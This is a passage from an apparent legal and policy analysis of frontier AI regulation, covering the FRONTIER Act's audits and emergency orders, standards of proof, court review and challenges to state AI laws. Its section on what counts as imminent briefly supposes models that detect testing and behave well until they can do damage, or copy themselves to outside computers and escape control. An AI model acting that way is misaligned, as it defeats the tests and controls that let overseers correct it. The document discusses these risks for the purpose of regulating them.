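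A model can pass the test despite such a large risk because the test compares totals. Suppose a further safeguard would cost $200 million a year and cut the chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50. It would prevent an expected loss of $10.4 billion a year, 52 times its cost. Reasonable care and the decision rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* would require the safeguard, but the bill's definition wouldn't, because the model already passes without it. The auditor's report must list the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels", which wouldn't include this safeguard.

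The same calculation sets a stricter limit for less valuable models. A specialised model worth $50 million a year would fail if its chance of causing the same catastrophe were above 1 in 2,600. Letting a popular product be 400 times as dangerous as an obscure one seems odd, but there is some logic to it, since society accepts more danger from things it values more, such as cancer drugs. However, a patient who takes a cancer drug gets both the benefit and the risk, while the people an AI catastrophe kills may never have used the model.

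The highest acceptable chance also depends on which benefits count, which the bill doesn't define. If people could get $18 billion of the $20 billion in benefits from models already on sale, the new model adds only $2 billion, and the highest acceptable chance falls from 1 in 6.5 to 1 in 65. An auditor who accepted the developer's sales forecast would miss this reduction.

The bill also doesn't say how sure the auditor must be. Suppose credible estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. The $20 billion model passes easily at the low end and fails at the high end, where the expected loss is $26 billion. The word "ensure" suggests that mitigation should be adequate across most of that range, while "anticipated" suggests that a best guess is enough. Auditors would propose their own methods when applying for a licence, and a new under secretary in the Commerce Department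 would decide whether they were adequate, so licensing decisions could effectively set the standard of proof.

Auditors would have some reason to be strict. Their licence would have to be revoked if a model they verified failed the test, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. They would have less to fear from victims, who could sue them only over death or serious injury and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

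An auditor's negative finding would not take a model off the market. The bill would fine developers that refuse to hire an auditor, withhold records or fail to respond to recommendations. It has no clear penalty for failing to fix inadequate mitigation, although Commerce Department regulations might specify when developers must take corrective action. Auditors would have to report at least every six months, but developers could release a model without waiting for a report. The bill therefore wouldn't authorise the testing rule.

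The department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even if dangerous models came to need less computing power.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's one power to stop a model would belong to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who concluded that a model's inadequate mitigation posed such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without an auditor's referral, including against frontier developers too small to need an auditor.

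The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes this as the burden of justifying the order.

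To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written finding and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary would have to lift an order, wholly or partly, once the danger was no longer imminent. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

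The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", which is not one of the three standards of proof that courts normally use. Federal contracting rules use the phrase for temporarily suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a weaker standard than a preponderance of the evidence. If judges borrowed that definition, the secretary could keep an order in place without showing that the danger was more likely than not to be real. Developers would presumably argue for a stricter standard.

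The burden is also lighter than it looks because the secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary chooses, would decide whether the secretary had met it. Courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. To overturn a final order in court, the developer would have to show that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Still, the default favours the developer over time. If the secretary can't support the finding, the provisional order lapses and the secretary can't issue another on the same facts. Under premarket approval, by contrast, a lack of evidence keeps the product off the market indefinitely.

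The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer facing informal pressure, like that reported over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, could sue if officials had acted on that ground. But the clause would not cover officials who gave a less urgent reason, so the bill would restrain officials more when they believed a catastrophe was imminent than when they saw a lesser danger.

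### Other federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development more broadly, but only for three years. The bill's narrower list arguably leaves room for a state to revive SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because that duty governs a developer's conduct rather than its disclosures or audits. A state version of the testing rule would probably not survive, because the list covers outside evaluations and approvals required before release.

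In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Senators were negotiating a different approach. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a bill for the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety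 bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but four days later no text was public.

A right to sue doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. If the government had to prove danger to a judge before a block took effect, the company could release the model until then. If a block took effect immediately and the company had to show that it was unreasonable, the model would stay off the market during the case, and perhaps afterwards. The negotiators had yet to write the provision that would assign the burden, so the Senate bill could be stricter or more lenient than the FRONTIER Act.

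In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 16 September, dozens of advocacy groups urged senators to have the government set binding safety standards instead, require independent audits, and let states go further. Binding standards would make individual cases much easier for an agency, which would have to justify each standard once, when writing it, and afterwards prove only that a developer had broken it. For example, if a standard required developers to keep model weights encrypted, the agency wouldn't have to show that an unencrypted model was likely to cause a catastrophe.

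Two other proposals are at an earlier stage. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed a framework. Outlines and frameworks can set goals, but the burden depends on specific wording such as "adequate evidence" or "reasonable care", which legislators often change late, as California's did with SB 1047.

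| Law or bill | Harm threshold | Who must show what | Standard | If nobody can show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | The state: that the developer was careless or the risk unreasonable | Ordinary civil proof | The developer may release the model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (enacted) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The state: that the developer broke a duty such as publishing, reporting or following its framework | Ordinary civil proof | The developer may release the model |
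| FRONTIER Act audits (pending) | Same figures | An auditor judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The auditor's professional judgement | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders (pending) | Same figures, and the risk must be imminent | The commerce secretary: that the evidence supports the order | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | The order lapses within 45 days |
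| Senate draft (no public text by mid-September 2026) | Catastrophic risks, not yet defined | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### What counts as imminent

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It is unclear whether the catastrophe itself must be close, or only the risk of one. A model that could help someone start a pandemic next year poses a risk today. If a present risk is enough, nearly every model that poses a catastrophic risk poses an imminent one.

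There is precedent for the broad reading. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court said that a law on waste that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" requires a threat that is present now, although people may not feel its effects until later. Regulators have also treated a steady toll of deaths as an emergency, even when no single disaster was approaching. In 1977 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, suspended the diabetes drug phenformin as an "imminent hazard" because it was killing patients each year by causing a build-up of acid in their blood.

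The bill's structure favours a narrower reading. Auditors are required to make an emergency referral only when inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that some inadequate mitigation doesn't pose one. Judges also tend to give a defined word some of its ordinary meaning, and most people would take "imminent" to mean about to happen. In *Reserve Mining*, the judges accepted that the dumping endangered health but refused to close the plant immediately, partly because the danger wasn't imminent.

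On the narrow reading, the secretary would need some sign that a catastrophe was near, and there may be none. Someone could get a model's help with a pathogen months before releasing it, without the developer noticing anything unusual. A model that could tell when it was being tested could behave well until it had a chance to do damage. If a model copied itself to outside computers, there might be only hours of warning, but developers have 72 hours to report a loss of control. An order issued after that would bind the developer, which might no longer control the copies. As the Bureau of AI points out, proposals for emergency powers assume that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it.

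A steady risk is also small over a short period. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 800 over the 45 days of a provisional order. Few people would call that imminent, and it probably wouldn't justify a suspension if the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. Suppose the model provides a tenth of the $100 billion a year that new frontier models are worth. Suspending it for 45 days would cost about $1.2 billion, so an order that removed all the danger would break even if the chance of a catastrophe killing 10,000 people during those days were about 1 in 105. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the break-even chance is about 1 in 10,500. The secretary should therefore need evidence of more than an ordinary background risk, but requiring that a catastrophe be likely within weeks would rule out many orders worth issuing.

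The case for a strict trigger rests mainly on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must normally give people notice and a hearing before taking their property. Emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The justices relied on the need for speed, the objective criteria that limited inspectors' discretion, and the prompt hearing available afterwards.

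The FRONTIER Act's later safeguards are weaker than those for mine operators. A mine operator could get an answer to a request for temporary relief within five days, but an AI developer might wait 30 days for a hearing decision and normally couldn't go to court until there was a final order. One political appointee could suspend a product worth billions of dollars, perhaps to punish a company that had criticised the administration. The word "imminent" is one of the few initial limits on that power, which is a good reason to keep it, or at least to replace it with something as demanding.

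The mining law suggests a better definition, though. It treats a danger as imminent if the danger could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone can correct it. This depends on how long a correction takes, so officials wouldn't have to predict when a disaster will happen. If a developer were about to publish the weights of a model that gave detailed help with biological weapons, the danger would qualify, because nobody can recall published weights. If the developer ran the same model only on its own servers and could block the dangerous answers within a day, officials could usually hold a hearing first. A model that might escape would be harder to classify, but the secretary wouldn't have to wait for an attempt and could rely on tests showing that the model was able to escape and that the developer couldn't reliably stop it.

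Even with that definition, auditors would find some models' mitigation inadequate when the danger wasn't imminent. Under the bill as introduced, the auditor would recommend changes, the developer would reply within 14 days, and the model would stay on sale. For these cases, Congress could give the secretary a milder power, such as stopping the developer from offering the model to new customers until it fixed the problem. A mistaken order of this kind would do less damage than a mistaken suspension, so it could reasonably require less evidence.

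## Defending a rule in court

Developers would almost certainly sue over the testing rule. A judge reviewing a federal rule looks for a statute that authorises it, a reasoned explanation, and a record of evidence that supports the explanation. Formally, the challenger must show that the rule is unlawful, but in practice the agency has to make its case before anyone sues. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged a rule only by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers can't defend it with new ones during the lawsuit.

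The leading case on agencies' explanations is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts. Four years later, under a new administration, it repealed the order because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that drivers could easily detach. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the repeal because the department hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags, the obvious alternative if detachable belts wouldn't work. An agency can also lose by ignoring an important part of the problem, by relying on factors Congress did not want it to consider, or by giving an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

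An agency defending the testing rule would therefore have to explain why it preferred tests to audits. It wouldn't have to rule out every lighter measure, as EPA had to in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, unless its statute required the least burdensome option. Under the same standard, a new administration would need good reasons to repeal the rule.

### Uncertain predictions and missing costs

Judges can be very tolerant of uncertainty. Before *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, though nobody could know this because no permanent repository had been built. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential".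 It helped that the commission had admitted the uncertainty and had used cautious estimates elsewhere in the same analysis.

The Court was nearly as lenient in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own, predicting that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. Its data were poor, but it had repeatedly asked the public for better data and received little. The justices unanimously found its prediction reasonable, noting that an agency has no general duty to commission its own studies.

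Both decisions would help an AI agency that had only weak evidence about *p*, the yearly chance of catastrophe. But the agencies in those cases had predicted that no serious harm would follow. Judges who defer to agencies' predictions would defer just as readily to an agency that looked at the same evidence and decided not to regulate AI.

Courts have been much less forgiving about costs. *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned mercury from power plants, which EPA could regulate if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding without considering cost. It later estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and have quantifiable direct benefits of $4 million to $6 million. Reductions in other pollutants would bring another $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits, but EPA had not relied on those when it decided to regulate. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes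 to four, that EPA should have considered cost at that stage. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and left EPA to decide how to account for cost. The D.C. Circuit then let the rule stay in force while EPA considered cost.

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit went further. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had issued a rule that made it easier for large shareholders to nominate company directors. The agency's statute required it to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court struck down the rule because the economic analysis was inadequate. Among other faults, the SEC had assumed frequent use of the rule when estimating its benefits but infrequent use when estimating its costs.

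An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it says that tests will prevent a fifth of catastrophes because testers will find dangerous abilities and delay models' release until developers fix them. It can't then leave out the cost of delay, which may be ten times the cost of the tests, by arguing that tests will rarely delay a release.

These decisions can be reconciled. An agency may be unsure how large a danger is if it admits this and explains its judgement, but it may not ignore a cost that its statute makes relevant, or use one assumption for benefits and another for costs. The D.C. Circuit allowed for this distinction in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), which concerned a rule about minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congress had ordered the rule, its benefits were mostly humanitarian and far away, and the judges did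 not require the SEC "to measure the immeasurable".

Agencies also lose when they fail to answer a good objection. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce air pollution that crossed state lines. EPA had calculated the required cuts assuming that 23 states would take part, and it had not adequately explained whether those cuts would still make sense if some states dropped out. Similarly, an AI agency should expect to be asked whether testing would still remove the estimated one-fifth of the danger if one large developer moved its training abroad.

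### Whether an old statute is enough

A rule fails in court if no statute authorises it, however strong the evidence for it. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice after 40 years in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves whether a statute authorises a rule.

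*Loper Bright* concerned a federal law that let the government require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data used to prevent overfishing. The law did not specify whether herring boats had to pay for the observers, and a 2020 rule made some owners pay an estimated $710 a day. An AI agency could face a similar dispute if a statute let it require independent tests without specifying who pays the testers, and a judge would no longer defer to the agency's answer.

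*Loper Bright* did not end deference to predictions like those in *Baltimore Gas*. Congress can still give an agency discretion by using words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate".

The *major questions doctrine* is a bigger obstacle for an agency that relies on an old statute. It requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), EPA had relied on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Court distrusted this claim partly because EPA had found a sweeping new power in an old provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programmes.

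Both reasons would count against a testing rule issued under an old statute. The tests are cheap by federal standards, but the power to delay a release would affect products worth perhaps $100 billion a year. Developers would also point out that members of Congress have proposed several frontier AI bills, but Congress has passed none.

An old statute might support some AI rules but not others. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. This was a fairly modest use of the Act, which expressly lets the government collect information from industry. But the Act's main purpose is to get companies to produce what is needed for national defence, so a judge would probably doubt that it lets officials stop a company from selling something.

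Emergency statutes have similar limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three that a 1977 economic emergency law did not authorise tariffs, although only three of the six majority justices relied on the major questions doctrine. The testing rule would therefore probably need a new statute, like the approval system that Mark and Scher describe.

Courts have given the government more leeway when it acts as a customer and cites national security. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" under a 2018 statute and ordered its products removed from department systems. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. According to LawAI, the majority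 used a dictionary definition of "manipulate" so broad that it covers nearly any deliberate design choice, and reviewed the department's security judgements deferentially.

LawAI argues that Congress meant the statute to address covert sabotage, not suppliers that openly state what their products won't do. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Even if the ruling stands, it gives little support to the testing rule, because deciding what the government buys is a much smaller power than deciding what a company may sell to everyone else.

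A new statute that named the models, the tests and the power to delay would remove most of these problems. Congress would also have to give the agency some guidance on when to use its powers. The lack of such guidance worried Justice Rehnquist in the Benzene case. That requirement is lenient, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for violating it since 1935.

### Asking a court to stop a feared catastrophe

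People who fear a catastrophe can ask a judge to prevent it even without a statute or a rule. The closest precedent is *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European organisation CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared it would create a microscopic black hole or another exotic object that would destroy the Earth. CERN's scientists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying planets or stars.

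The judge dismissed the case in September 2008 without deciding who was right. Sancho and Wagner had relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies only to major federal actions. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the project's cost, and did not control the project, so the judge found that the Act did not apply. By the time of the ruling, CERN had already sent its first protons round the ring.

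The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason, lack of *standing*. To sue in federal court, a person must have a real or threatened injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" was not enough. They added that the feared injury, the destruction of the Earth, could not be blamed on the American government's failure to write an environmental study.

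Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed the severity of the harm more directly when it rejected a similar complaint that year. It held that even a complainant who alleged that the experiments could destroy the Earth had to give a coherent account of how they might do so. This is close to the European rule that precaution requires more than conjecture. The complainant did not need to prove that a disaster was likely, but did need some argument about *p*, however large *L* was.

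*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, criticised American courts for having no good way to handle such a claim. The usual weighing of losses on each side fails, because even a tiny chance of the end of the world outweighs almost any other loss, as the extinction figures for the testing rule showed. Judges also can't estimate that chance themselves, and nearly all the physicists who could advise them worked in the field whose experiment was at stake.

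Johnson suggested that judges examine the safety assessment instead of the physics. They could ask whether the theory behind it was settled, whether the work contained mistakes and whether the people who did it had a stake in the result. He observed that scientists' reasons for calling colliders safe had changed as new theories undermined earlier ones.

The chance that a risk assessment is wrong can matter more than the probability it gives. Suppose an assessment puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such assessment in 1,000 is badly wrong, and the true chance in those cases is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure. Johnson's approach would suit AI well, since judges could evaluate a developer's conflicts of interest and earlier errors more easily than its models. But it would also be easy to abuse, because nearly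 everyone who knows a frontier model well either works for a developer or has publicly criticised one, and both sides could call those experts biased.

Small risks sometimes give people standing. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit found that the group had standing in a case about a chemical that damages the ozone layer, because an expert calculated that the chemical would give skin cancer to two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members. An AI safety group of the same size could offer a similar calculation. A catastrophe that killed 10,000 Americans would kill about 15 of its members, and if the chance of such a catastrophe were 1 in 100 each year, an average of between six and seven members would die over 45 years. But there would also be a 64 percent chance that no catastrophe happened in that time, and so no member died. A judge would probably find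 this harm more speculative than a steady number of cancers, and ask where the 1-in-100 estimate came from.

The group would also need to identify a law that the developer or the government had broken. If nobody has standing, or no law applies, the activity continues. Regulated companies can usually show an injury more easily because the rule costs them money, though the challengers to EPA's asbestos ban failed to prove an injury in November 2026. Courts are therefore more likely to hear claims that a precaution is too expensive than claims that the lack of one could kill people.

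### Free speech and the least restrictive means

If a rule affects speech, the Constitution can shift the burden of proof to the government even where the statute doesn't. How much the government must prove depends on the kind of speech:

| What the law does | Level of review | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates conduct, not speech | Rational basis | The challenger must show that the law has no conceivable legitimate reason |
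| Makes a company disclose plain facts about its own product or service | *Zauderer*, after a 1985 case | The government must show that the duty is reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Regulates other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | The government must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law |
| Compels opinions, or restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means |

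Strict scrutiny under the First Amendment works much like the least-burdensome test, because the government must show that a proposed lighter measure would be less effective. It has a larger effect, though, because Congress can't repeal the First Amendment the way it can repeal a least-burdensome test.

The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to risk reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the danger. The judges said the law made companies give opinions about which content was harmful and act as censors for the state, rejecting California's argument that it was a rule about data and product design. They thought the state could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents and children, or enforced its existing criminal laws.

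The judges also wrote that a duty to report other kinds of risk to the government might be lawful. They objected to California's law because the risk to be reported was exposure to disfavoured speech. That reasoning gives some protection to a duty to report catastrophic AI risks, such as pathogens, cyberattacks and models that escape control. It gives less protection to a duty to report whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon, because those answers are text.

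A newer ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more worrying for frontier AI laws. The Ninth Circuit decided the case, which concerned two California climate disclosure laws, on 9 November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The panel treated those figures as commercial speech, comparable to product warnings for investors, and held that the requirement probably passed intermediate scrutiny. It credited studies in which such reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

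By contrast, the panel found that the requirement to report emissions from a company's suppliers and customers probably failed strict scrutiny, because the company doesn't control those emissions. It found a separate law on climate-related financial risk probably unconstitutional entirely, because in its view the law made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question". The ruling is preliminary, and either side could ask for a rehearing, which WilmerHale thought likely.

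California's SB 53 has elements of both kinds. A report that a model broke out of a test environment is a fact about the developer's own operations. A judgement about whether a model could contribute to killing 50 people looks more like the climate-risk report, although it concerns the developer's own product. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting developers write their own safety frameworks, so the state doesn't dictate their opinions. Incident reports are probably the easiest part of the law to defend in court, and summaries of catastrophic risk are probably the hardest. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

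California could still win under strict scrutiny, because preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. It would have more difficulty showing that no less restrictive rule would work. A developer could suggest that the state test publicly available models itself. The state could reply that it would learn nothing from those tests about models that developers use only internally, such as some of those in the Hugging Face incident.

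Another AI case may soon clarify how much factual disclosure a state can require. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law, but a trial judge refused to suspend it. California defended that decision by arguing that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, and that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

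A testing rule would be easier to defend if it required developers to run tests and hand over the results than if it required them to publish an opinion on the model's danger. The power to delay a release would still be the part most open to legal challenge, because judges may treat it as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Restrictions on publishing AI research would be even harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a system for classifying research as an ordinary prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A gradually growing risk would rarely meet that standard.

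### Burdens on interstate commerce

State laws face a constitutional limit that the federal testing rule would not. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as preventing states from burdening that commerce too heavily, even when Congress hasn't legislated. If a state law doesn't discriminate against other states, judges apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arizona order that effectively required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have meant building a $200,000 packing plant.

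The challenger has the burden of proof, and the "clearly excessive" standard makes it heavy. But the test includes a weak minimal-burden rule, since judges may consider whether the state could have achieved its purpose with less effect on interstate trade.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The justices rejected the argument that this alone made the law invalid, and upheld it five to four. Three of the five in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh producers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four of the five thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce.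 Most of the nine justices still accepted that courts could apply the *Pike* test.

If California adopted the testing rule on its own, developers would probably test every model they sold nationwide, at a cost of $200 million a year. California has about 11.5 percent of the country's population, so a catastrophe that killed 10,000 Americans would kill about 1,150 people there, a loss of $15 billion. Counting only those deaths, the rule breaks even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 15, compared with 1 in 130 when deaths nationwide are counted.

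Developers would emphasize that calculation, but it might not win the case. *Pike* concerns burdens on interstate commerce, not every cost to a company, and a rule can fail a cost-benefit test without its burden being clearly excessive. Deaths prevented are easier to compare with money than the moral concerns in *Ross* were. The developers' argument would be stronger if several states required different tests, since each additional test would add cost and delay but reduce the danger only slightly.

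### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have written a minimal-burden rule for AI into law. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, requires government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. It defines a compelling interest partly as one that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The Act therefore applies something like strict scrutiny even to computing restrictions that don't involve speech.

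The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government must produce evidence. A Montana agency that wanted the testing rule would have to show that audits would not be enough, and hardly any data exist comparing the two. The Act lists some interests as compelling, including making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy. But it doesn't mention catastrophic misuse of a general-purpose model, so a court would have to decide whether preventing it is a compelling interest.

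The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has promoted a version of the Act, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar measures. An ordinary statute limits agencies and local governments more than the legislature, which can override it with a later law. A right to compute in a state constitution would be much harder for the legislature to override. Neither could stop the federal government from issuing the testing rule, because valid federal law overrides state law.

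### The suits against state AI laws

In 2025 Congress twice dropped proposals to block state AI laws, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Enforcement in the Wake of Trump Executive Order*. The December 2025 executive order then moved the effort to the courts by creating the AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department. *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* reports that an internal memo of 9 January 2026 set up the Task Force with representatives from several of the department's offices and directed it to consult the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, about which laws to challenge.

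The Task Force can't cancel a state law on its own. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slow process in which the Commerce Department refers a law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge has to grant an injunction. The executive order does not override state law, so the Justice Department has to rely on the Constitution or a federal statute.

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. Secure Privacy lists four grounds for the suit: compelled speech, regulation of conduct outside Colorado, unequal treatment and vagueness. The Justice Department moved to intervene two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes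 in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls this apparently the first federal attempt to challenge a state AI law in court since the December order.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). By July the state had repealed the law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The suit may have added to the pressure for repeal, but it apparently ended without a ruling that other states could learn from.

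xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The company sued on free-speech grounds five days before the law took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department filed in its support, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed. Techdirt, in *Judge* (2026), objected that losing a constitutional right shouldn't stop being irreparable because the victim took almost three months to sue.

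That case shows how a default can decide a dispute before a court rules on the merits. A company that wants a law suspended must usually show that it will probably win, that it faces irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours it. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge found "without hesitation" that this balance favoured Minnesota. A state that could show a risk of mass deaths would start with a similar advantage, although that risk would be much harder to document than the harm from fake nude images.

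States have also lost in court. In September a federal judge restricted enforcement of a Montana law that required disclosures on AI "deepfakes" in campaign material (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The ruling protects only a former state legislator and his political action committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*).

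None of these cases tests the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. A challenge to those laws would most likely combine the compelled-speech argument from *Sanchez* with a claim about interstate commerce. The business groups in *Sanchez* also raised a commerce claim, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), but they have so far won on free-speech grounds. Despite the threat of federal suits, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

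### What the testing rule's record should contain

An agency preparing the testing rule should assemble its record as if a lawsuit were certain:

| What the record should contain | The challenge it would answer |
|---|---|
| The statutory words that authorise the tests, the charge to developers and the delays | Judges no longer defer to the agency's reading |
| A range for the yearly chance of catastrophe, with its sources and the reasons for discounting experts who disagree | The risk is speculative |
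| Results from trial tests: what testers found, what developers had missed and what they then fixed | Nothing shows that tests remove a fifth of the danger |
| The costs of tests and delay, based on the same assumptions as the benefits | The agency counted costs and benefits inconsistently |
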